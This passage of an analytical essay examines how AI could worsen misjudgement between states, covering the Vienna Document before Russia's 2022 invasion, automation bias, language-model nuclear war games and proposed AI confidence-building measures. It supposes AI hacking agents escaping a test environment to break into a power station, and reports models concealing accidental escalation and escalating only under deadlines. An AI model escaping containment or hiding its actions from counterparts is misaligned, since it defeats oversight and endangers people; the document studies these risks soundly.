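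When Russia did not answer within 48 hours, Kuleba called for a meeting. He argued that Russia had to keep its promise of military transparency if it was serious about common security, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Russia's foreign ministry said it had replied on 14 February. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that the ministry also refused to attend the meetings, saying Russia was not carrying out any activity it had to explain. According to a Russian account on the website Embassy Life, the reply accused Ukraine of massing troops, shelling civilians in the Donbas and using its request to distract attention. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reports that Ukraine rejected the reply because it was late and did not answer the questions.

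Ukraine's delegation told the OSCE that Russia had stayed away from the consultations on 16 February and from the joint meeting of members two days later. At the joint meeting, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January (Carpenter, 2022, *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting*).

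Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia used the same procedure to ask about the troops in Belarus. Their request led to a meeting on 14 February (OSCE, 2022). Belarus was willing to take part, and it spoke when all the OSCE members discussed unusual military activities on 16 February. Eight days later Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarusian territory.

The procedure did produce a warning, which was Russia's failure to answer. Suppose a government had put the chance of an invasion at 50 per cent, and thought a peaceful state would answer properly four times out of five and an attacker one time in five. Russia's failure to answer should have raised its estimate to 80 per cent. The warning would have been weaker for governments that had watched Russia in 2014, when, according to Kyiv Post, it also failed to answer a Ukrainian request. By February 2022 the United States already had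 better evidence from its own intelligence services.

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Ukraine did not order a general mobilisation until the day of the invasion, and NATO governments had made clear they would not send troops to fight. The Vienna Document could not change Putin's mind either, because he was not acting on a mistaken fear that Ukraine was about to attack. His most serious misjudgement was about Ukrainian resolve, which Russia could not have learned from the data Ukraine sent it every year.

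### Breaches as a warning

*Undermining a measure of confidence* (Hughes, 2021) examined how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian military exercises between 1980 and 2017. The size and make-up of an exercise seldom changed NATO's view of Moscow's intentions, but apparent breaches of confidence-building rules did, because officials took them as a sign that Moscow did not feel bound by its commitments. In 1984, for instance, NATO noted that the Soviet Union had properly announced an exercise of 60,000 troops but had invited no Western observers.

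This makes the rules useful as a tripwire, but it can also increase suspicion. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024) describes exercises as a continuing source of conflict during the Cold War, despite measures meant to make them less alarming. Hughes's findings concern what NATO believed, and don't show that those beliefs were correct or that the rules made war less likely.

### The Vienna Document since the invasion

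The OSCE's Vienna Document still exists, but it no longer works between the states most likely to fight. Russia has largely stopped carrying it out, including the annual data exchange, and the war has made normal inspections in Ukraine impossible. Most other members still share data and visit each other's units, but many of them are allies with little reason to fear each other.

The text of the Vienna Document has not changed since 2011. Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, NATO countries and others proposed lower thresholds and more inspections, but Russia refused to negotiate while it believed NATO was trying to contain it. In November 2023 Russia formally left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which it had stopped observing in 2007. NATO members then suspended their participation.

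### Can caution encourage an aggressor?

The failure in 2022 suggests that measures do little against a determined attacker. Pottinger and Turpin argue that the caution behind such measures can even make an attack more likely. They start from Blainey's claim that leaders go to war when they are optimistic about the result. A government that fears provoking its opponent may arm its friends too slowly, cut back its patrols or offer concessions. The opponent may then conclude that it can win easily.

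Applying this argument to Taiwan, Pottinger and Turpin say Beijing knows that a collision at sea will not lead to war unless somebody wants one, but Washington does not know this. Suppose American leaders think one collision in ten would lead to war, while Chinese leaders put the risk at one in a thousand. China then has little to fear from flying dangerously close to American aircraft, and may hope that the United States will reduce its patrols. Pottinger and Turpin also argue that China suspends military talks so that it can demand something for resuming them, which they call "manufactured leverage". If Washington cared less about the talks, China would gain less by suspending them.

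Their cautionary example is the American decision to hold back weapons from Ukraine before President Biden met Putin in 2021. They think Putin probably saw it as weakness. This is plausible, but no record of Putin's reasoning confirms it. If Putin had been acting out of fear, as in Jervis's spiral model, holding back the weapons might have calmed him.

Much of the argument is about concessions, which are separate from confidence-building measures. The United States can sell weapons to Taiwan and still take calls from China. It kept building warships after signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and governments can use a hotline to threaten as well as to reassure. Pottinger and Turpin accept that trying to reduce the risk of accidents is reasonable. Their criticism is strongest when a government gives up something that deters its opponent in exchange for a measure, or keeps offering concessions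 to restart talks.

Their recommended remedy also requires communication. If Xi Jinping is too confident of a quick victory, he has to learn that Taiwan is stronger or that the United States is more willing to fight than he believes. Visible exercises and military sales may persuade him more than a private message would, but without an explanation he may take them as preparations for an attack. Ashford (2021), in *Reality Check #1*, argues that the United States has relied too much on military build-ups and too little on confidence-building, and that this has increased the danger of escalation with both China and Russia.

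### China's objection to safety rules

Chinese officials object to safety rules for almost the opposite reason. The United States regularly sends ships and aircraft to observe Chinese forces near China's coast. Rules that make these patrols safer also make them easier to continue, so by agreeing to them China would be helping its rival spy on it. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. He pointed out that the incidents were happening near China, not near the United States.

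The objection is partly about moral hazard, as when a driver with a seat belt takes more risks. American behaviour would have to change a great deal to cancel out the benefit. If a rule halved the danger of each patrol, the United States would have to fly twice as many patrols to cause as many accidents as before. China can accept this arithmetic and still refuse such a rule, because it objects mainly to the patrols and not the accidents. If danger makes Washington less willing to fly patrols, Beijing has a reason to leave some of the danger in place.

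The United States replies that international law allows military ships and aircraft to operate beyond a country's territorial waters, and that China does the same. In 2014, for example, a Chinese intelligence ship watched an American-led naval exercise near Hawaii. As China's navy operates farther from home, it may gain more from rules that protect such missions, much as the Soviet navy did by 1972. But American forces still spend far more time near China than Chinese forces spend near the United States, so the benefits are unequal.

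The two criticisms cannot both be right about how safety measures affect American patrols. Pottinger and Turpin fear that Washington will pull back because it is worried about accidents, while Beijing complains that safety rules allow the patrols to continue. Detailed rules that let patrols continue would address the American critics' concern better than China's. If Washington reduced its patrols to obtain talks, that would address China's concern better.

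### When measures are most likely to help

Confidence-building measures have the clearest record where both governments want to avoid a war over the event in question. The American and Soviet navies competed everywhere, but neither gained from an accidental collision. By contrast, Russia had already massed an invasion force by February 2022. *Lessons from confidence building measures* (Herbert, 2014), a review mostly of conflicts inside countries, makes a similar distinction. It finds that confidence-building suits parties that distrust each other, but not cases where the real obstacle is a lack of political will.

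Measures also work better when the other side can easily check them, as it can with missile launch notices. Practitioners whom Herbert cites favour steps that are reciprocal, gradual and verifiable. Vague promises can do damage because each side may believe the other has broken them. The research on ceasefires suggests that an outside monitor may help if neither side trusts the other's reports.

States most need confidence-building measures when relations are bad, which is also when it is harder to agree on them. The annual US-Soviet naval reviews were valuable because they continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas China has often suspended its military talks with the United States during disputes. A measure that the armed forces treat as routine may be more likely to survive a dispute than one that depends on a meeting between leaders.

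Reciprocity is hardest during a war. *Costly Signals*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considers how Russia and Ukraine might begin to reduce the fighting, although each deeply distrusts the other and many of their attacks take place far from the front. It suggests that each side show restraint where both have something to gain, in the expectation that the other will respond. A pause in strikes on power stations would fit this approach. Each side could see within hours whether the other had kept to it, and could resume its attacks if not.

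## Does AI make misjudgement between states more likely?

AI could make governments misjudge each other more often because much of it is hidden from other governments, and because it works quickly and sometimes in ways its owner did not intend. Russia and Ukraine, for example, can each see within hours whether the other has bombed a power station, but not how well the other's military software works or what advice it gives to commanders. AI could also help governments notice their mistakes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers AI's use in nuclear forces too recent to show which effect is stronger. Most of the evidence therefore comes from arguments about how AI might be used, experiments on people and simulated crises.

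### Strength that nobody can count

Two drones may look identical even though only one has software that can find targets when the enemy jams its radio link. A software update could remove the difference overnight. Horowitz points out that other states cannot directly observe how much a weapon does without its operator. The owner also has good reason to keep the weapon's strengths and flaws secret.

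Secrecy makes each side less certain, but it leads to war through mutual optimism only if both sides overrate themselves. Suppose states A and B have evenly matched forces, and each thinks its software raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A puts its chance of winning at 65%, while B puts A's chance at 35%. If war would cost each side 10% of the value of what is in dispute, A will not accept less than 55% of it and B will not let A have more than 45%, so they cannot settle. If each overrated its software by only 5 points, they could still settle.

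Horowitz expects such overconfidence to be most common soon after a technology appears, when people expect more from it than it can do. Later, people may trust it too little. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that already worked well. Leaders who doubt their own weapons have less reason to start a war, but they may also underrate an opponent who has the same weapons and uses them better.

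### Less time to check a warning

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent. Horowitz describes how this speed could affect nuclear weapons even if no AI controls them. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, or give local commanders advance authority to fire them. Leaders with only minutes to decide are also more likely to rely on intuition.

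In the surprise-attack game, an alarm raised the estimated chance of attack from 5 to 49 per cent, which was enough to make a frightened state strike. Suppose officers have time for a second check, which clears 80 per cent of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of real ones. If the alarm passes the check, the estimate rises to 81 per cent. If it fails, the estimate falls to 11 per cent and the state waits. Nearly half of all alarms would fail the check, so losing the time for it could be very dangerous.

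Horowitz notes that AI could also provide that time by recognising a missile launch sooner. It might reduce false alarms too. If the system gave a false alarm on one peaceful occasion in a hundred, instead of one in twenty, false alarms would fall by four-fifths. But each alarm would now mean an 83 per cent chance of attack, so officers would find it harder to dismiss the remaining false ones.

This improvement is useful only if the system is as accurate as its operators think. No country has data on many real nuclear attacks, so developers have to train the program on simulated ones. It may then fail to interpret something unfamiliar, as the Norwegian research rocket was to Russian radar crews in 1995. An enemy might also feed it false data. If a government trusted the program enough to remove its watch officers, nobody would be there to question an alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

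Horowitz doubts that many governments would go so far. Armed forces want equipment that works, test it heavily and dislike giving up control over their most destructive weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out a fully automatic launch, but it doesn't ensure that the person involved will question the machine's output.

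### Acts that nobody ordered

An uncrewed boat that turns sharply to avoid debris may look as if it is attacking a nearby warship. It has no captain to explain the turn by radio, and its owner may need days to find out why it happened, so the other side could mistake an accident for a deliberate act. Horowitz adds that a government would find it hard to prove that something its software did was an accident. An attacker could also falsely blame a malfunction, and outsiders could check the claim only by examining code that no armed force wants to share.

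Uncrewed systems can also make an incident less serious. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Governments may take more risks with drones as a result, but they have less reason to retaliate when one is lost.

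AI agents raise a similar problem in computer networks. Suppose an American company is testing agents on hacking tasks, and the agents escape the test environment and break into a Chinese power station's computers. Nobody ordered the attack, and the company may not notice at first that its agents are responsible.

Investigators in Beijing might trace the attack to the United States and ask for an explanation. Until the company learned what had happened, American officials could deny responsibility in good faith and be wrong, which would make their later account harder to believe. Governments have tolerated a lot of deliberate hacking without going to war, so a mistake like this would be most dangerous during a crisis, when an intrusion might look like preparation for an attack.

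### Proxy wars

AI may also lead governments to misjudge third states. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could draw in great powers. They argue that Cold War proxy conflicts never led to a war between great powers because governments managed them, not because the risk was low. American and Soviet leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, and could restrain or disown the forces they armed. For example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea, and American officials who knew kept quiet.

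Autonomous weapons could make such restraint harder if they act before a patron can intervene, or if their victims assume that the country that supplied the weapons also controls them. Forged video and other disinformation could make it harder for the great powers to agree on what happened.

Kempkey and colleagues break the risk of great-power war into steps and multiply their probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that great powers back opposite sides in one conflict in five, that one in twenty of those conflicts puts them under serious pressure to escalate, and that diplomats defuse nine in ten of these crises. The chance that a conflict leads to a great-power war is then one in a thousand. If AI reduced the diplomats' success rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the risk would double.

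Kempkey and colleagues judge it somewhat likely that proxy conflicts will increase the risk of great-power war as AI advances. They stress that such judgements concern the direction of the change, not its size, and that the effect could be limited if AI also improves crisis management. Their claim about the Cold War depends on definitions, because the Korean War began between two smaller states and ended with American and Chinese armies fighting each other.

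Smaller wars also let other governments see how AI weapons perform in combat. That could correct false beliefs about strength, but Kempkey and colleagues expect it mainly to speed up competition to build them.

### How AI could correct errors

Governments collect far more satellite pictures, radio signals and public reports than their analysts can study. Software that searches this material could detect that an army has brought fuel and field hospitals to what it calls an exercise. Smaller countries could buy commercial satellite pictures and use such software to analyse them without a large intelligence service. Better analysis would reduce errors about capabilities and make false notices of exercises easier to expose.

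Software could also help with some of the biases Jervis described. Leaders find contradictory evidence easier to explain away when it arrives piece by piece, and a program could show them all of it together. It could also record their forecasts and remind them which had failed. But leaders would have to want this help, and in 1967 Nasser continued his build-up despite his own chief of staff's report.

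A program can also repeat its owner's mistakes. The American presidential review of the 1983 war scare describes a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted factors. Soviet experts chose those factors, so the model's result depended on what they thought had decided earlier wars. Likewise, a modern system trained on reports from officers who had orders to look for signs of attack would probably find many such signs.

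Resolve would still be difficult to measure. More satellite pictures in 2022 would not have shown Washington how hard Ukrainians would fight, though better analysis of opinion polls and of Ukraine's army might have helped.

### Secure forces and the temptation to automate

Horowitz argues that how cautiously a state uses AI depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and allow it to retaliate. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from reacting a few minutes sooner, so it has little reason to rely on a program that might fail. But a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may think the extra speed is worth the risk of failure.

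The Soviet Perimeter system fits this argument. By most accounts, it was designed to allow retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leadership. If it detected a nuclear strike and received no reply from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States, where the Air Force general responsible for bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21.

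Secure nuclear weapons alone may not be enough to make a government cautious. Russia already had many nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, but in 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead. Horowitz offers two plausible explanations. Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, and autocrats may favour automation because they don't trust their own soldiers to obey a launch order.

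AI could also weaken the confidence that Horowitz's argument depends on. Drones and sensor networks might track mobile missile launchers or submarines passing through narrow waters. A state that expected to lose these forces would have more reason to automate its response or to strike first.

Horowitz thinks it would still be very difficult to destroy all of a country's missile launchers in one attack. The attacker would have to find all the launchers at once, send their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, about five would survive on average. The chance of destroying all of them would be less than 1 per cent. Submarines would also be hard to find, because underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate. But leaders act on what they believe about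 these odds, so exaggerated claims about AI surveillance could frighten a government whose forces were still safe.

### Do people trust machines too much?

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had misidentified the plane as an enemy missile. Horowitz attributes the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft that year to false confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

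In an older experiment that Horowitz cites, people monitored a system either alone or with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

Relying on a machine can still be sensible. An officer who is right 80 per cent of the time would make half as many mistakes by always following a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time. Reliance becomes automation bias when the officer ignores evidence that would expose the machine's errors. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Either tendency could be disastrous in a warning centre.

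Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

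This pattern suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make officials worse at using it. However, the members of the public who identified aircraft in the survey lacked radar officers' training, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group's trust in AI more closely matched the AI's reliability, and the group was less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and attributes the lower risk to training in decision-making and AI.

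The result is encouraging, but it comes from people at an academy, not from senior commanders in a crisis. It also concerns individual judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that military leaders may decide to rely on a flawed system, and the operator may then have little chance to correct it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how AI models behave in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential studies from 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries, and most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear war. In the other, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

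*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

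In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This figure appears to include threats to destroy cities, because those rank above a limited strike on his scale. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a simulated accident raised a lower choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

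GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In the four open-ended games, it lost every time to the other models and usually avoided nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the tactical nuclear level in every one. An evaluator who saw only the open-ended games would have called it cautious.

Payne's scoring rule probably explains some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing ground. In one scenario, Payne also told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that waiting meant certain destruction. A model that followed these instructions would escalate even if it had no general tendency to do so.

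Nuclear use was also less frequent than the share of games suggests. By one of Payne's counts, models chose an option at or above the tactical level 28 times before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions, or 11 per cent.

### How well the models predicted their opponents

Payne's record of predictions is more relevant to misperception. Each action had a hidden score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, so he could measure how far each prediction was from what the opponent did.

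| Model | Average error, in points | Average tendency | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Overestimated escalation by 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Underestimated escalation by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Overestimated escalation by 55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponent's resolve, while Gemini tended to exaggerate its opponent's hostility. The scores make the models look more accurate than they are in conventional crises, because all the non-nuclear options above the status quo lie between 3 and 100. A model would be only 40 points off if it expected its opponent to recall an ambassador and the opponent instead sent troops across the border. The scale also makes small errors about nuclear options look large.

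The worst errors came when an opponent's incentives changed. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. On the turn before the deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. In another game, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that earlier bluffs were hiding a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat. Gemini had relied on its opponent's past behaviour even though the deadline had given the opponent a reason to act differently.

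The models also misread accidents. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced at least one nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and told only the model whose choice it had replaced. The instructions invited that model to consider explaining the accident, but no model told its opponent that the act was unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and as evidence that the other side was aggressive or unreliable.

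Payne compares this with the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But the opponents saw only the act, with no explanation, so they had little reason to suspect an accident. The silence of the models that had escalated by accident is more troubling. An accidental escalation could gain territory under the rules, so a model might have done better by saying nothing, whereas a real government that had fired a missile by mistake would usually want its opponent to know.

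### The same question, different answers

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. Experts in international relations wrote the scenarios, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. They asked each resulting question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

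The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of these answers. They recommended threats much more often, so nuclear options overall ranged from 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE to 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models. GPT-5.2 was in both this study and Payne's, where it reached the tactical nuclear level in 64 per cent of its games. Part of the difference is that a game contains many decisions and only one has to reach that level for the game to count. Payne's deadlines and scoring rule probably explain much of the rest.

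Repeating a question often changed the answer:

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

An official who asked only once could therefore mistake a chance result for a firm recommendation. If a model suggested a nuclear threat one time in five, four out of five officials would not see that suggestion. The study used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, and another setting might make them more uniform. Uniform answers would not necessarily be better, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

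On average, the models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because the two countries have different forces and policies. An intelligence service using the same models to forecast North Korean behaviour would still need to check whether they exaggerated the danger. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

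Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of diplomacy. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. The original choice between cooperating and refusing had made the models look less flexible than they were.

### What simulations can show about governments

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to human players, so their results cannot show whether the models are more reckless than people. A model has no family or country to lose, and Payne suggests that the absence of fear may help explain why the norm against nuclear use had so little effect in his games. A fair comparison would have experienced officials play the same scenarios under the same rules. But people in a war game also know that nobody will die, so even this comparison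 would not reproduce the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962.

Simulations are better at finding faults in particular systems. If a model changes its advice when someone repeats the question, or becomes far more aggressive when it has a deadline, a defence ministry should know before giving it to staff who write crisis options. The tests have to be repeated for each new model. All three companies whose models Payne tested have since released newer ones, and 21 games were too few to detect small differences even between the models Payne tested.

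According to Jensen and colleagues, the seven nuclear-armed states other than Israel and North Korea have all promised in some form to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. For those states, the immediate question is how AI advice affects the people who decide. A model that often suggests nuclear threats may do little harm if officials treat it as one source among many, but it could matter a great deal if a limited knowledge of AI leads them to trust it too much. Researchers could test this by giving a model's advice to some officials in a simulated crisis but not to others, and comparing how accurately each group judged the opponent.

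## Which confidence-building measures for AI have been proposed, and how would they work?

A defence ministry can test an AI adviser on its own officials but not on a rival's. Proposed confidence-building measures for AI try to make up for this by adapting Cold War practice. One state would describe its AI systems to another, demonstrate them, explain accidents involving them, or promise not to use them for certain tasks. The table groups the main proposals by the error they might prevent.

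| Error | Proposed measure | Who tells whom | Why the other side might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming that a rival is fielding untested systems | Published testing rules, system cards | A ministry or company tells the public | Test sites and staff cost money |
| Misjudging what a rival's AI weapons can do | Demonstrations, exchange of plans and budgets | A ministry tells foreign officers | They see the weapon work, and can compare plans with later purchases |
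| Taking a malfunction for an attack | Markings, rules for uncrewed craft, contact points, incident reports | The owner tells the state affected | Others can watch how the craft behaves |
| Taking a forgery for a real statement | Signed recordings, watermarks | A government labels its own messages | Only the holder of a secret key can sign |
| Fearing an automated nuclear launch | Promises of human control, crewed launchers | A nuclear-armed state tells its rivals | Keeping the promise suits the state that makes it |

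*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, is an early list of options for armed forces, with the drawbacks of each. In 2023, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the measures participants suggested.

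### Untested systems

Armed forces may cut testing short because they expect their rivals to do the same. Suppose states A and B can each field an autonomous drone now or spend another year testing it. If both test, A's payoff is 0. If only A rushes, its payoff is −3 because of the risk of accidents. If both rush, A's payoff is −6, and if A tests while B rushes, it is −10 because A falls behind. With these illustrative figures, A prefers that both test, but it will rush if it thinks the chance that B is rushing is above about 43 per cent.

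Governments could lower that estimate by publishing how they test military AI and what standard it must meet. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other states to conduct them without publishing its own findings on particular weapons. A statement about testing is easy to make, so Horowitz and Scharre would have governments back it with heavy spending on test facilities and staff. Armed forces also want weapons that work, so a claim to test them is more plausible than most claims about military restraint.

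The drawback is that a rival who learns to test better will also field better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an accident-prone one. The answer probably depends on the system. Both sides gain if a rival's missile-warning software gives fewer false alarms, but a state has much less reason to help a rival's attack drones find their targets.

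AI companies publish system cards for their models, which describe what a model is for, where it fails and what happened when testers deliberately tried to make it misbehave (red-teaming). A company can publish a card without giving outsiders the model itself. For military uses, Shoker and colleagues want cards to also cover how people work with the system, including the risk that they rely on it too much. In July 1988, such reliance contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby ship, the *Sides*, had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but kept this to himself because he thought the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system had better information.

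Outsiders can seldom confirm what a card says. A card may describe a model before the company added safety training, while the public can use only the later version. A government could also exaggerate or understate what its model can do. The workshop therefore recommended joint red-teaming by several companies or countries. This would let a rival's experts see some failures for themselves, but it requires more trust than publishing a card.

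Participants also wanted companies to share datasets for testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as questions about biological weapons. Small companies that can't afford many outside experts would benefit most. These datasets could slow the spread of weapons, but governments would learn little from them about each other's intentions.

### Hidden capabilities

Miotto proposes starting with measures that cover hardware rather than code. If a state sends an AI-guided surveillance drone to its border, he argues, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. The Vienna Document already requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the other members. An army could do the same with an armoured vehicle that plans its own route, letting foreign officers see what the vehicle does without giving them its software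 or training data.

Miotto also suggests adding AI to the information members exchange about their defence plans. A state would report which AI-equipped weapons it intends to buy, what it expects to spend on research, and how its military doctrine is changing. Other members could ask questions, and senior officers could discuss the answers at the Vienna Document's seminars on doctrine. He does not expect members to amend the document soon, so all of this would be voluntary. His proposals leave out warships and nuclear command because the document does not cover them.

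A state has a motive to demonstrate its weapons if an opponent underrates them, so demonstrations are useful for correcting an opponent's excessive optimism. They are less useful for reassurance, because the state can show a weaker version and keep the better one for wartime. Observers learn roughly the least the weapon can do, and even that is uncertain if a hidden operator could be steering it.

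### Accidents that look like attacks

In 2021 a United Nations report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. Experts disagreed about whether it had attacked without a human order. If outsiders can't settle such a question months later, a government under attack will find it much harder to tell whether a human ordered the strike.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or a radio signal. Pilots already use visible signals, such as tipping a fighter's wing to show the missiles underneath. A marking is weaker evidence than the sight of real missiles, because it doesn't prove that the craft is autonomous. A state might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous so that it could later blame a collision on a malfunction. The label is also vague, because many craft switch between remote control and autonomy during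 one mission.

A hotline would let the owner explain an accident, but with AI the owner may not yet know what went wrong. The most useful early message may therefore be what the owner will do next, such as grounding similar drones until it finds the cause. The other side can check whether it does so. The owner may be unable to keep even this promise if jamming has cut the link to a drone that is already flying. Horowitz and Scharre compare the problem with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they had not heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier.

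States could also report incidents to each other. Miotto proposes that they share the location, the type of equipment and what happened, such as a drone crossing a border or identifying the wrong target. European states could send these reports over the secure network they use for Vienna Document data, and name contact points to answer urgent questions. The 2023 workshop also proposed a database of incidents involving foundation models. Its participants could not settle what should count as an incident, or why a company would report one that embarrassed it. Other industries encourage reporting by removing names from reports or sending them to a trusted third party.

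### Two uncrewed boats in disputed waters

Suppose states A and B both claim a reef and patrol it with uncrewed boats. Two of the boats are two nautical miles apart and approaching each other at right angles. Both are travelling at 20 knots and will collide in a little over four minutes unless one turns.

Under the international collision regulations, a boat that has another on its right must keep out of the way, and the other boat should hold its course. Software can follow that rule, but other rules are harder to apply because negotiators wrote them for ships with people aboard. Every vessel must keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". A crew that doubts another ship's intentions sounds five short blasts, which helps only if someone hears and understands them. The regulations also call for the judgement of an experienced sailor, and allow a ship to break the normal rules to escape immediate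 danger.

An operator on shore could take over, but if she needs three minutes to notice the problem, study the picture and send an order, the boat has little more than a minute left to turn. If the link fails, nobody is aboard to answer the radio.

The boats could cause trouble without colliding. Suppose A's boat keeps at least 500 metres from any other vessel, while B's boat follows every foreign vessel at 300 metres. B's boat will keep chasing A's as it retreats. Both programs are working as designed, but A's government sees a pursuit, and B's may see an intruder heading for its coast.

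It also isn't clear what legal protection uncrewed boats have. The 1972 naval agreement and the law of the sea both define a warship partly by having a crew under military discipline, so a government could argue that a boat without a crew is only equipment. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, then returned it a few days later.

To make the encounter safer, A and B would have to change several things:

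- Their agreement would define ships in a way that includes uncrewed ones and says whether the other side may board or seize them.
- Each boat would broadcast its identity and position, and a radio frequency on which a person will answer.
- Both navies would program the same minimum distance. The American navy has resisted fixed distances for pilots, but software needs a number anyway, and if both boats used 500 metres the chase would end.
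- A boat that lost contact with its operator would show it. Crewed ships that cannot manoeuvre already display two red lights, one above the other, and navies could agree on a similar signal.
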